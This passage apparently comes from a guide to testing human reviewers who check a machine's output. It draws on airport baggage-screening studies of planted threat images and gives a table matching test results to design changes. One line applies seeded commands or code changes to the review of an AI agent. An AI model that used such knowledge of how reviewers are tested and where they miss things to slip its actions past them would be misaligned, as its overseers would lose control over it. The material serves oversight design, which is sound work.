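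That experiment tested whether artificial-looking plants are easier to find, but not whether screeners memorize particular plants. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two image libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing each threat from four angles. A screener who saw the average of 345 plants per half-year would have seen each object five or six times in four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in detection came from familiarity.

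Screeners who see threats only as planted images may also come to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. Covert tests with real objects counter this habit and test hand searches as well.

New equipment can make the old planted threats useless. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon explain in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that scanners which build a three-dimensional image make it much harder to insert a threat convincingly. Organisations that plant commands or code changes should likewise expect to rework them whenever the agent or the review screen changes.

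### Which result should change the design

| Result | What to change first |
| --- | --- |
| The pair has a high d′ but misses too many cases | Lower the threshold for stopping a case |
| People catch fewer of the machine's misses when they see its verdict | Show the evidence without the verdict, or ask for a judgement first |
| People working alone miss the same cases as the machine | Give them information or tools the machine lacks |
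| The pair does no better than the machine alone | Find the cause of the shortfall, and if it can't be fixed, remove the human review |
| The pair does worse than people alone | Remove the filter, or let it only add stops |
| The machine's score falls on new cases | Send more cases to people until the machine is repaired |
| People's unaided score falls between tests | Restore practice, with feedback |

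Moving a threshold is usually the easiest change. In Gan and Gan's example, the pair misses 8.9% of errors with 5% false alarms. Accepting 10% false alarms would halve the misses to about 4.4%, with the same people and the same checker.

Removing human review needs the most evidence, because reviewers who add nothing on the harms the filter was built to catch may still be the only protection against other kinds. The organisation should repeat the test with seeded cases from outside the filter's coverage before it removes the reviewers.

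People's unaided score can fall because they are paying less attention or because they have lost skill, and more practice may not help with attention. A short session in which half the cases are harmful helps to tell the two apart. Reviewers who do well in the session but badly in their daily work still know what to look for, so they are more likely to benefit from more frequent seeded cases or shorter stretches of reviewing. Reviewers who do badly in both need training.

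The time of each miss is also useful. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. If an airport with that schedule found the same decline in its own data, it would have good reason to rotate screeners sooner at busy times.
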